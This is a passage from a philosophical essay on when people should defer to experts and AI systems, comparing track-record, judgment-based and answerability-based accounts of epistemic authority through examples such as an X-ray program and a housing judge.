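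Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's way out fails. If the patient's medical reasons have no weight, he can't use them to overturn the doctor's authority. They can still make the advice seem absurd, though, just as an optical illusion persists after one knows that it is an illusion. To be justified in rejecting the advice, the patient needs reasons from outside medicine, and Grundmann thinks laypeople usually have some:

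- **Social reasons.** If doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would probably have heard about it, so most doctors must disagree with this one.
- **Logical reasons.** Five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them calculates that each owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the division, because a share can't be larger than the whole.
- **Reasons from other disciplines.** If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a layperson can object on grounds of physics.

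Grundmann considers eight outrageous claims and finds outside reasons to reject six of them. The other two are the doctor's claim about the pills and a pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, and they are exceptions only when the layperson lives in an isolated community with no access to other experts. He accepts that it could then be rational to believe the doctor, though he adds that the high stakes might call for a second opinion.

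The original example is too easy for Grundmann. Four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, so the patient can reject the advice by arithmetic. A harder case would be a doctor in the isolated community who means to prescribe 4 pills a day but writes 40. A person can swallow 40 pills a day, and the prescription doesn't contradict itself. The patient's only reason to doubt it is that large doses of medicine can be poisonous. That is medical knowledge, so under preemption he can't use it. Jäger makes the general point that in some situations none of Grundmann's outside reasons will be available.

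Grundmann considers the objection that an outrageous claim may be a sign that the expert has made a slip. He replies with his example of the widgets under red light. However vividly red the widgets look, Fred can't use their appearance as evidence that his colleague was wrong about the light. But the comparison doesn't work, because the widgets would look red even if the colleague was telling the truth. By contrast, a dose that looks absurdly high is much more likely if the doctor made a slip than if he didn't.

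Suppose the doctor makes a mistake in one prescription out of 1,000. Half of the mistaken prescriptions look absurd to patients, as do one in 10,000 of the correct ones. A million prescriptions will then include about 500 that look absurd and are mistaken, and about 100 that look absurd but are correct. A patient who finds his prescription absurd should therefore be about 83% confident that it is a mistake.

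Grundmann's better argument is that many true claims seem outrageous to laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies about 85% of people don't switch. Similarly, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which hardly anyone expects. In fields like these, a feeling of absurdity is weak evidence that a claim is false, because correct answers so often produce it. It is much stronger evidence when the claim is about a dose of medicine. On the total evidence view, the feeling can have a different weight in each field, while on Grundmann's view it has no weight in any.

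Social reasons are weaker when people haven't reached their views independently. Grundmann points out that if 1,000 laypeople, each only slightly better than chance, do a calculation independently and all get the same result, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough. But people brought up on the same teaching are not independent. This matters for Lackey's objection that preemption makes it rational for members of a white supremacist group to believe their leaders. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must in fact be better placed, but he admits that this won't help people who have picked the wrong authority.

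Even when Grundmann's social reasons are available, they allow only mild dissent, since a patient who rejects one doctor's advice because other doctors would reject it is still siding with the medical profession. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* similarly argues that some qualified versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

### Deferring part of the way

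In formal models, a person decides how far to move her credence in an answer instead of simply adopting or rejecting it. Lange cites a 2021 model by Sofia Bokros that supports the total evidence view on grounds of accuracy, meaning how close a person's credences are to the truth. Jäger quotes a definition by Bokros on which an authority is someone whom the user judges to have higher expected accuracy than the user would have alone.

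A user who is certain that the source is such an authority, and that it has taken account of everything she knows, should adopt its credence outright. If she is less than certain, she should move only part of the way. Suppose the junior doctor has read an X-ray as clear and puts the probability of a tumour at 25%. The source puts it at 90%. She is 80% sure that the source is an authority that has already allowed for what she saw, and otherwise she would ignore it. Her new credence should be

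0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%.

If she were completely sure of the source, the same formula would give 90%. So under weighing, someone with no doubts about the source should defer fully, but a finite record never removes all doubt. The 80% can also change once she hears the answer. A patient who was 99% sure of his doctor should be much less sure after hearing about the 4,000 pills.

Another approach defines deference in terms of decisions. According to *Deference and Delegation*, an informal online series, you should defer to someone when you would prefer them to make decisions for you. *Deference Done Better*, by Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021), develops a formal version, in which deferring to an expert means preferring to use the expert's opinions for any decision. This account also covers "modest" experts, who are unsure how far their opinions deserve deference.

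This is a demanding standard, as the X-ray case shows. Suppose a treatment is worth giving only if a tumour is more than 80% likely. Before the junior doctor looks at the image, she should be happy to let the source decide, because a yes from it would make a tumour 90% likely. If she then looks and sees no tumour, a yes from the source would make a tumour only 75% likely in her view. The source would still act on its 90%, so she should want to make this decision herself. If the treatment were worth giving at 60%, she could leave the decision to the source, since they would both treat after a yes. Looking at the image has therefore ended her deference in the strict sense, although she would still hand over many decisions.

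### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI systems. He thinks a user should normally defer to a system that has proved to be an authority, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
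- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

These conditions bring Lange closer to Grundmann than the names of their views suggest. Both let the user keep evidence that the source hasn't considered, and both let her use disagreement among authorities. Where none of the four conditions applies, Lange's rule is to defer. The program has examined the same image as the junior doctor, so her reading doesn't obviously count as something the program failed to consider, and the rule seems to require her to set it aside. Yet under Lange's general definition, she should integrate the program's output with her own reasons. If she does, a disagreement should leave her 75% confident in the program's answer rather than 90%.

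A hospital doctor might be able to check all four conditions, but a lay user would find it much harder. Suppose a patient uploads a phone photograph of her chest X-ray to a program and gets the answer "yes". To check the domain, she would have to know what sort of images the makers tested the program on, and whether those included phone photographs. She also can't detect bias or recurring errors from a single answer, so somebody has to collect and publish the results for many patients.

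She can look for a conflicting authority by asking a radiologist or trying a second program. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and they disagree, each has an even chance of being right, so she should withhold belief. But she needs a reason to think the second source is as good as the first. Agreement between two programs may also be weak evidence that they are right if they learned from the same images.

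The condition about independent reasons fits her case best. She may know that the spot was already on an X-ray taken 20 years ago and hasn't grown. Lange suggests that users could give a system such information and ask it to reassess, but a program that accepts only images can't use it. She also has to realise that the old X-ray matters, and a person without medical training might not.

Lange acknowledges that his account is demanding. A system needs sustained accuracy and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users need a way to tell when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks few current systems qualify, though some medical imaging programs come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results. He also claims that his account helps preserve human expertise, because specialists have to stay alert to the system's mistakes. This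 benefit goes to specialists such as radiologists, who have the skill to spot those mistakes.

The patient can't assume that the program works in her case just because she has no evidence that it doesn't. On Lange's account, a system has to demonstrate its reliability before anyone has reason to defer to it. If the program's makers have published nothing she can check, she is justified in withholding belief until she has asked a doctor.

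## The case that an authority must be able to judge particular cases over time

Supporters of preemption and of the total evidence view disagree about how to use a source's answer, but both assess the source mainly by how often it is right. On a third view, it also matters whether the source can judge particular cases and keep doing so as cases accumulate. The main arguments for this view come from Aristotle, Kant and John McDowell, none of whom was writing about track records.

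### Why general rules have exceptions

In the chapter *Of equity* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how an equitable decision can be just when it departs from the law, which is also supposed to be just. He answers that equity corrects the law. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so they lay down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. When it fails, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have decided if he had been there. In another translation, *Book 5*, equity is "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality".

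Suppose a town's housing law makes tenants forfeit their deposit if they leave before the lease ends. A burst water main floods a flat, and the tenant moves out five months early. If the lawmakers meant to protect landlords from people who walk out of habitable flats, they would have made an exception for floods had they thought of it. The judge should therefore order the deposit returned.

Aristotle thinks such failures come from the variety of human affairs, not from a fault in the law or the lawmaker, so better drafting wouldn't prevent them all. He compares a good decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the outline of each stone. But the judge isn't free to bend the law however she likes. If she returned the deposit out of pity for the tenant, she wouldn't be deciding as the lawmakers would have.

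"Always adopt the source's answer" is also a general rule that holds in most cases. If the source is right 90% of the time, the rule fails in one case out of ten. Aristotle gives us reason to expect such exceptions, but not to think that anyone can spot them. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, an unusual fact likewise overturns a formula's prediction. Only evidence can settle whether people who look for such facts do better than the formula.

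### Why rules can't supply the skill of applying them

The town could amend its law so that tenants keep their deposit if the flat is unfit to live in. But someone would still have to decide whether a flat with one damp bedroom is unfit. Kant called the ability to do this "judgment", which he defined in the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the capacity to subsume under rules, meaning to tell whether something falls under a given rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*).

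Further rules can't replace this capacity. The town might add that a flat is unfit if damp covers a tenth of its walls, but then someone has to tell damp from old paint, and a rule for that would need applying too. At some point a person has to see that a rule applies without consulting another rule. Kant thought people could practise this talent but not be taught it. He remarked that a doctor, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

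Kant's argument works against replacing judges with a rulebook, but it is much weaker against replacing them with machines. A thermostat needs no second rule to turn on the heating at 18 degrees, because its makers built it to react that way. Engineers can train an image-reading program on thousands of labelled X-rays until it sorts new ones well, without giving it a definition of a ragged edge. This training is closer to practice than to instruction. Kant shows that anything that applies rules needs some ability besides following rules, but not that only a mind can have that ability.

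McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that good judgment about how to act cannot be codified in general principles. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in each situation. He rejects the assumption that, if she acts rationally and consistently, she must be following a principle from which she could deduce the right action once she knew the facts. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before.

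The pupil's first 500 answers were all correct, but they fitted his strange rule as well as ours. He could misunderstand any further explanation in the same way. Yet the rest of us know how to continue the series. McDowell concludes that, even in arithmetic, knowing how to go on in the same way doesn't rest on a formula that guarantees each step. So the lack of a formula in ethics isn't a sign that moral judgment is irrational or arbitrary.

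A university seminar handout, *Virtue and reason III* (2019), sets out McDowell's related argument from hard cases. Two people may argue about a moral question until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." If the answer followed from principles, the question would be hard only in the way a long calculation is, and a clever enough person could settle it. McDowell thinks some moral questions are hard in a different way. Someone who believes in principles can reply that the two people haven't been clever enough, so the argument will mostly persuade readers who already share McDowell's view of such disputes.

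*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the more exact claim that no finite list could detail all the exceptions to moral principles. Choosing principles without exceptions might avoid this problem, but applying them would still require judgment. For example, perhaps having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other reasons outweigh it. Someone would still have to weigh the promise against the harm of keeping it.

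These arguments don't clearly favour people over programs. The human brain is a finite physical system, so if people can recognise what kindness requires without a code, at least one such system can do it. McDowell's argument is about principles that people can state and apply, and the millions of numerical settings in a trained program aren't principles of that kind. He also doesn't contrast judgment with reliability, since he describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity.

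### Someone's view of what should be done

In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz argues that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how those people should behave. Aristotle and Kant don't discuss this condition. Raz adds that people must be able to identify the directive without reopening the questions it was supposed to settle.

Raz's first condition follows from his model of the arbitrator, whose decision is supposed to reflect the reasons on both sides. If the parties toss a coin, their agreement may bind them to accept the result, but the result doesn't reflect anyone's assessment of their dispute. The condition is fairly weak because it requires only that the decision be presented as someone's view, so an arbitrator who barely read the papers could meet it.

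Raz used the condition against Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, on which the law includes the principles that best justify past legal decisions. Such principles might never have occurred to anyone, so Raz denied that they could have authority. A program trained on a court's past rulings might likewise pick up a pattern that no judge had noticed or endorsed, and its output in a new case would then be nobody's view of what should be done. A printed checklist, by contrast, expresses its authors' views about kinds of case, even though they never considered the particular case at hand.

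This condition is much less plausible for beliefs than for directives. A thermometer reading isn't anyone's view of the temperature, but we're justified in believing a good thermometer. The X-ray program's answer may not be anyone's view either until a doctor endorses it. On Raz's account, that would be a reason to deny that the program can have authority over what the hospital does, but it wouldn't be a reason to doubt that the patient has a tumour.

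### A judge and her earlier verdicts

So far, judgment has been something that a person could exercise on a single case and then forget. A judge also has to make her verdicts fit together. Suppose that before the flood, the housing judge let a landlord keep the deposit of a tenant who had left for a job in another city. After the flood, she returned the tenant's deposit. These two verdicts are consistent, but they don't settle why the flood made a difference. It might have been because the flat was unfit to live in, or because the tenant wasn't to blame for leaving. Three more tenants who left early then come to court:

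- One couldn't sleep because a workshop upstairs ran its machines all night.
- One went abroad to look after his sick mother.
- One left a bath running and flooded his own flat.

If blame is what matters, the first two tenants should get their deposits back and the third shouldn't. If fitness is what matters, the tenant with the sick mother should lose his deposit, and the one who left the bath running should apparently get his back.

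Suppose the judge decides that what matters is whether the flat was fit to live in, and that a flat where nobody can sleep is unfit. She returns the deposit in the noise case and refuses it in the case of the sick mother, explaining that the tenant's flat was habitable. The bath case is more awkward, because applying the same reasoning would reward a tenant for flooding his flat. She can instead "distinguish" the first flood by pointing to a difference between the two cases that justifies a different result.

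In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz sets two requirements for distinguishing a precedent. The judge's new rule must be the old rule with a further condition, and it must still support the result in the old case. She could rule that tenants recover the deposit if the flat became unfit through no act of their own. This adds a condition to the old rule and still supports the old result, because the first tenant didn't burst the water main.

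She may later conclude that her verdict about noise was wrong. If she has the power to overrule it, she can announce that she will no longer follow it and explain why. But she shouldn't refuse the next tenant with a noisy neighbour while letting the earlier verdict stand. Precedent can preserve mistakes as well as good decisions, so a judge who remembers her past verdicts but never revises them could be consistently unjust.

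We can't tell from a score whether a judge does any of this. Imagine 50 pairs of tenants' cases, where the two cases in each pair are alike in every relevant respect. Two judges each decide 90 of the 100 cases correctly. The first judge's ten mistakes all come from one wrong view about noise, so she never treats the two tenants in a pair differently. The second judge's ten mistakes fall at random, so in about nine of the 50 pairs, one tenant wins and the other loses. An appeal court could correct the first judge by explaining one point about noise, but it would have to find the second judge's mistakes one at a time.

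Greater accuracy shrinks this difference. A judge who made random mistakes in only 1% of cases would decide the two cases differently in about 2% of the pairs, so where each question has one right answer, a nearly perfect judge is also nearly always consistent. But some legal questions have several acceptable answers. If landlords must give "reasonable" notice of an inspection, 24 hours and 48 hours might both be fine. Once the judge has settled on 48, though, it would be wrong to let the next landlord give 24 without explaining the change. The earlier verdict helps determine the right answer in the later case, so a source with no access to its earlier verdicts will get some of these questions wrong.

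X-rays are different, because what a radiologist concluded last week has no effect on whether today's patient has a tumour. Consistency over time still helps to detect mistakes. If she reads the same 1,000 X-rays twice, some months apart, and changes her answer on 60 of them, we know without any biopsies that at least 60 of her 2,000 answers are wrong. Such a check could be especially valuable in ethics, where it is hard to establish independently who is right. But it catches only some mistakes, since a source that answered "no" to everything would pass.

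### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith applies a similar idea to machines in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which includes calculating and classifying, and they often do it far better than people. Judgment, in his sense, is deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. A system capable of judgment would have to distinguish its picture of the world from the world, care whether the picture was right, and be prepared to give it up. Smith thought no existing system did this, but he didn't claim that no machine ever could.

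Suppose someone sends an X-ray of a dog's chest to the program in the running example. A radiologist would ask why a dog was on the patient list, but the program can only print "yes" or "no". Its makers could add a filter for dogs, but the next image might show a plastic training dummy. A defender of track records would say, correctly, that these failures are ordinary facts about the program's reliability. But Smith can explain why the program fails where the radiologist doesn't. She is trying to find out about a patient, so she notices when the image doesn't show one.

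Smith wrote before chatbots were widely used, but *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument about generative systems, which produce text by predicting likely continuations. People making judgments check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise their conclusions. According to the paper, generative systems cannot internally test, withdraw or defend a claim, a problem that persists even when their answers are accurate and becomes more dangerous as the systems improve.

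This conflicts with the view that a record is enough, since on that view every gain in accuracy strengthens the case for deferring. But the contrast with people is less sharp than it sounds, because developers can connect a language model to a search engine and have it check a draft answer and replace it. The paper's claim is about what happens inside the model, while a user relies on the whole system, including any checks around it. We would need to test such systems to find out whether they revise their verdicts for good reasons.

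In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that even very accurate AI systems are not experts, because expertise requires understanding, which these systems lack, and abilities that they don't display. The argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise in terms of a thinker's intellectual abilities. It responds to scholars who would grant such systems expertise and authority over people. If those scholars are right, people may have a duty to rely on the systems' predictions. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper's claim covers large language models, and AI systems can have at most "weak authority" in certain contexts.

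The paper also proposes a better candidate for expertise, the hybrid agent formed when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking. This hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and the paper argues that questions about trust and duties to believe should concern it, not the program by itself. The paper adapts the idea from Croce's work on groups. Croce's earlier *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* defines authority by the abilities that different kinds of authorities need, in opposition to both Zagzebski and Jäger.

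The hybrid proposal fits a skilled radiologist who knows what the program is good at. It is less convincing when the person makes the answers worse, as the junior doctor did when she overrode the program but couldn't tell which disagreements she had right. Ferrario and his co-authors could deny that she had successfully made the program part of her thinking. But suppose a doctor who understands tumours well gets only 880 X-rays right when she works with the program, which gets 900 right alone. The hybrid would then have the understanding but a worse record than the program alone. A patient who wants to know whether she has a tumour should prefer the program's answer, unless she has some further reason to trust the hybrid in her case.

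### Instruments and experts

People can rely on an instrument without thinking that it judges anything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people don't usually treat clocks and calculators as authorities, as they do doctors, but that many now treat generative AI tools this way for tasks such as summarising patient consultations. Philosophers disagree about whether people should behave this way.

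Éloïse Boisseau thinks that comparing AI systems to human experts misleads people. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), she criticises arguments that treat both as "black boxes", on the grounds that a layperson can't follow how a specialist reaches a diagnosis and nobody may be able to follow how a program does. Their conclusion is that if laypeople may trust the specialist blindly, they may trust the program blindly too. Boisseau disputes both the comparison and the conclusion. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to presenting such systems as able to "make decisions" and "issue diagnoses".

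An expert's opacity differs from a program's in at least one important way. A radiologist may be unable to explain how she recognises a tumour, but she can reconsider her judgment when a patient tells her about an old X-ray, which a program that accepts only images can't do. A chatbot can at least respond to such information, so this difference separates the radiologist from only some programs.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has misunderstood the purpose of the analogy. Its defenders don't need to show that an AI system is an expert, only that it could be a source of epistemic authority and trust. Majszak and Sartori also argue that AI is a new kind of case, in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, calling a program an instrument doesn't show that it lacks authority. But the fact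 that a program could be both doesn't show that any particular program exercises judgment, and a supporter of the third position would still ask for evidence that it does.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) also classify medical AI as an instrument rather than an authority, but for a different reason. They adopt Popowicz's account, in which medical practice gets its authority from the scientific method behind it. Medical AI uses a different method, so they think it lacks this authority even when it is accurate. This argument is about the source of a doctor's authority, so a patient could accept it and still believe what the instrument indicates.

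Scientists already rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Many philosophers think that scientists can depend on work they don't understand only if they trust a colleague who does, and Inkeri Koskinen worries that with an opaque program there may be no such colleague. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that relying on an opaque system doesn't require this kind of trust, and presents AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. If that is right, a program can give scientists good reason to believe something about a protein even if neither the program nor anyone else has exercised judgment on that protein.

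### Two sources that always agree

A defender of track records can accept much of this but reply that judgment matters only because it makes a source reliable in new cases. Someone who understands why the flood made a difference will probably do better with the next unusual tenancy than someone who has only memorised the law. On this view, nothing of value would be lost if something other than judgment made the source equally reliable.

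To test this reply, we need two sources that are equally accurate in every actual and possible case, one of which judges while the other doesn't. Let the first be the housing judge. The second is an impossibly large book with an entry for every dispute that could come before her, combined with every possible history of earlier verdicts. A clerk looks up the entry and reads out the answer. Nobody worked the answers out, since a faulty printing press produced the book by a fluke, but they match what the judge would decide in every case. They even include her mistakes and her later corrections. (The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981, which conducts conversations by looking up replies, to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.)

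A defender of track records would conclude that someone who knows the book's answers match the judge's has equal reason to believe either, because both give her the same answer with the same chance of being right. The book also meets whatever the time element requires, because its entries reflect earlier verdicts. Preferring the judge would never change what she believes.

Supporters of the third position could answer that the book isn't an authority. It has no view about tenants, and Raz's condition implies that its entries can't bind anyone. They could also question whether the two sources are equally accurate. When either 24 or 48 hours' notice would be acceptable, the judge settles the matter by choosing one. The book's entry is 48 only by a fluke, so nobody has settled the matter. If the town wants to use the book, someone with the power to decide will have to adopt it, and that person's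 decision, not the book, will bind landlords.

This is a good answer for disputes that someone has to settle, but it doesn't apply to X-rays. Imagine a similar book whose entries match a good radiologist's answers for every possible X-ray. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on anyone's decision, so the book can be as accurate as the radiologist. A patient who somehow knew this would have as much reason to believe the book as to believe the radiologist.

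The patient might still want the radiologist for her explanations. The book could also contain explanations and answers to every question a patient might ask. Those explanations wouldn't be anyone's reasons, but a patient who could follow one and see that it was correct would understand her case just as well.

Moral expertise is harder to classify. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce compare accounts of it as epistemic authority, as skill in acting well, and as a mixture of the two, and they argue against reducing it to any one model. A book of correct moral answers might qualify as an epistemic authority, at least for those who don't require an authority to have beliefs. But it would have no skill in acting well, because it doesn't act. So someone might reasonably believe the book about whether to keep a promise and still look for a person to learn from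 by example.

The defender of track records therefore wins the argument about belief, but only because the example includes a source's answers in all possible cases, which no real user can observe. The junior doctor has a sample of 1,000, and a tenant may know of only a few dozen verdicts. When the housing judge explains that the tenant who left the bath running loses his deposit because he caused the flood himself, other tenants learn how she would probably treat someone who left a window open in a storm. They couldn't have learned this from the number of cases she had decided correctly. Her explanation is evidence about cases that haven't arisen yet, provided she decides cases for the reasons she gives.

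## The case that an authority must be answerable

A tenant who thinks the housing judge got his case wrong can ask for her reasons, appeal against her verdict or report her to the body that appointed her. He can't do any of this with the lookup book, even though its entries match her verdicts. Some philosophers think this difference helps decide who deserves deference, because an authority must be answerable for what it tells people. That could mean at least three things:

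- The source must take responsibility for what it tells people.
- It must give reasons when someone challenges it.
- It must be open to sanction or correction when it gets something wrong.

A source can meet one of these demands without meeting the others, so each demand needs its own argument. An anonymous pamphlet may give excellent reasons, but its readers have nobody to complain to if it misleads them. A retired radiologist who tells a friend to take her word about his X-ray accepts responsibility, but she may be unable to explain what she noticed, and she no longer has a licence to lose. A horoscope company that refunds unhappy customers faces a sanction of sorts but has no good reasons to offer for its predictions.

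### Giving one's word

The argument about responsibility comes from the "assurance view" of testimony, where "testimony" means telling people things in general. Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

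Peter Graham's review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* illustrates the difference with beer. If you watch me head for the fridge, obviously after another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If I tell you there is, I have also made myself responsible for your belief, and you can complain to me if there isn't any.

Moran argues against treating a person's words as just one more piece of evidence. He points out that a clue usually loses its force once we learn that someone left it on purpose. A detective who discovers that a suspect's enemy planted a cigarette butt will stop treating it as a sign that the suspect was there. People nearly always speak on purpose, often to influence what others believe, so if their words were only evidence, we should be just as suspicious of them. Graham replies that whether a deliberate clue loses its force depends on why someone left it.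 He seems right, since a hiker who piles up stones to mark a path does so deliberately, and the pile is a good guide for that very reason.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it's noon. If he thinks she has given him no reason to believe it, he slights her. He doesn't slight her if he has just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he doubts the watch, not her. He also need not slight her if he only overhears her telling somebody else, since she hasn't invited him to believe anything.

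On Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a hearer that p when she asserts p intending him to gain an entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. The entitlement is "prima facie", meaning that other information can defeat it. In return, the speaker takes on a burden, because the hearer can hold her accountable for producing a reason if someone challenges him. If she has none, she has misled him.

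Moran and Hinchman differ about bystanders. Suppose the radiologist tells a surgeon that a patient has a tumour, and the junior doctor overhears. On Hinchman's account, only the surgeon receives the special entitlement. According to Graham, Moran thinks the surgeon and the junior doctor get the same reason to believe it, although only the surgeon has a right to complain if it's false.

### Passing a challenge back

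Benjamin McMyler makes the link between taking responsibility and giving reasons more explicit. Suppose the surgeon asks the junior doctor how she knows there is a tumour. If she got the answer from a blood test, she has to defend the test herself. If the radiologist told her, she can send the surgeon to the radiologist. In McMyler's *The epistemic significance of address* (2013), this right to "pass the epistemic buck" belongs only to the people a speaker addresses, not to overhearers.

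McMyler's account has trouble explaining what liars owe their hearers. According to Hinchman, in a review of McMyler's book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, McMyler thinks that insincere speakers only pretend to take responsibility, so their hearers have no right to pass challenges back to them. Hinchman objects that someone who can't or won't meet an obligation may still have it. A patient deceived by a quack can surely demand an explanation, even if he shouldn't count on getting a good one.

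The right to pass a challenge back to the source does not guarantee that the source has good grounds. The junior doctor may be entitled to send the surgeon to the radiologist even if the radiologist only guessed. Buck-passing also does not show that testimony is more than evidence. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, report that Sanford Goldberg uses it to argue that people who explain testimony as ordinary evidence can still treat the knowledge it provides as distinctive. Baker and Clark think a stronger notion of buck-passing supports the opposing side.

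With the X-ray program, the junior doctor can't refer the surgeon to anyone who can explain why it gave this answer about this patient. If the surgeon runs the image through it again, it will print "yes" again. The people who built or tested the program can explain only why it tends to be right.

### How a layperson can judge an expert's conduct

Reasons are of limited use to someone who can't follow them. Most citizens can't check a climate model, and they can't wait until 2100 to score its predictions either. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks how public policy can depend on such research and still be democratic. Her answer is that citizens can make reliable second-order assessments, which means judging the experts instead of the science. She gives four kinds of thing to check:

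- **Expertise.** A doctorate in the relevant field counts for more than one in another field, and active research that other specialists cite counts for more still.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, earlier scientific fraud, and misrepresenting what opponents have written.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** This is a matter of being accountable to other inquirers. An expert falls short by avoiding peer review, or by repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it without responding to the refutation. Promoting crackpot theories on other subjects also counts against him.
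- **Consensus.** Once citizens have identified the trustworthy experts, they should find out whether those experts agree.

The test of epistemic responsibility is particularly useful because it lets a layperson benefit from reasons she can't assess. She may not know whether a critic's statistical objection is correct, but she can often find out whether the expert answered it. If he kept repeating the original claim for ten years without addressing the objection, she has some reason to doubt him.

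Anderson's criteria work best when there is no track record to consult, and they should carry less weight when there is one. Suppose a weather forecaster ignores his critics and publishes nothing, but has correctly predicted whether it would rain on 950 of the last 1,000 days. The fact that he ignores critics is a poor reason to disregard his forecasts, though it would matter more if he had supplied the record himself.

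To judge the X-ray program, a patient would have to apply the criteria to its makers. Even without knowing anything about tumours, she could ask whether they let outsiders test it, whether they published its failures as well as its successes, and what they did when a hospital reported a mistake.

### Knowing better and having the right to direct

The demand for sanctions is easiest to defend where authorities give orders. Darwall objected to Raz that knowing better doesn't give anyone the standing to direct others. A financial adviser may know far better than her client how he should save for retirement. If he ignores her, he may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged her, and she has no standing to reprimand him. On Darwall's view, someone with a right to command also has the standing to hold people to account if they disobey, and expertise doesn't confer that standing.

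In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall imagines someone standing on your foot. You could point out that it hurts, which gives him a reason to move that would apply to anyone able to stop the pain. Or you could demand, as the person whose foot it is, that he get off. The demand gives him what Darwall calls a "second-personal" reason, which depends on your standing to make demands of him and on his being accountable to you.

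Darwall thinks that telling someone a fact does not work like this, and Hinchman's review of McMyler explains why by comparing telling with commanding. A military commander who is a poor strategist may still be fully authorised to give an order, and then her soldiers must obey it. An unreliable speaker gives her hearers no comparable reason to believe her, whatever office she holds. McMyler answers that telling does resemble commanding, because a person who takes someone's word doesn't work the matter out for himself. Hinchman replies that such a person may skip working out whether the claim is true, but he still gets no reason to believe it unless the speaker is reliable.

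So Darwall's objection to Raz doesn't directly support the view that a source of beliefs must be open to sanction, though it does bear on how institutions use a source's answers. If a hospital requires a biopsy whenever the program prints "yes", the program's accuracy helps to show that the rule is sensible but doesn't explain why doctors must follow it. Their obligation depends on the hospital's position, and the hospital has to answer for the rule to its doctors and patients.

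### Trust, reliance and betrayal

People also want answerable sources because they want to trust them and not merely rely on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes trust as depending on another person's goodwill. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

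Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) replaces goodwill with a "participant stance", the attitude we take to people when we are ready to feel betrayed if they let us down and grateful if they don't. In his example, students in a drama class take turns closing their eyes and falling into the others' arms. You can decide to trust them to catch you without being sure that they will. This is one reason to distinguish trust from belief, since nobody can simply decide to believe that a spot is a tumour.

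In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner separates two meanings of "trust" that are easy to confuse. Trusting *that* someone is at work this morning is just a prediction, while trusting them *to* be there is an expectation they can let down. A track record directly supports the prediction, but it supports the expectation only when it shows something about how that person treats people who depend on them.

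C. Thi Nguyen disagrees with restricting trust to people. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that one important kind of trust means no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't wonder halfway up the cliff whether it will hold. She has made it part of how she acts, and if it fails, she may feel something much closer to betrayal than to disappointment with a weather forecast. Nguyen thinks people trust their phones and search engines the same way.

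His account of the psychology is plausible, and it explains why such trust is both useful and dangerous. The climber couldn't climb if she checked everything all the time. But an unquestioning attitude also leaves a person least able to notice when a source has stopped working, so it makes sense only if somebody checks the source, just as somebody has to inspect the climber's ropes.

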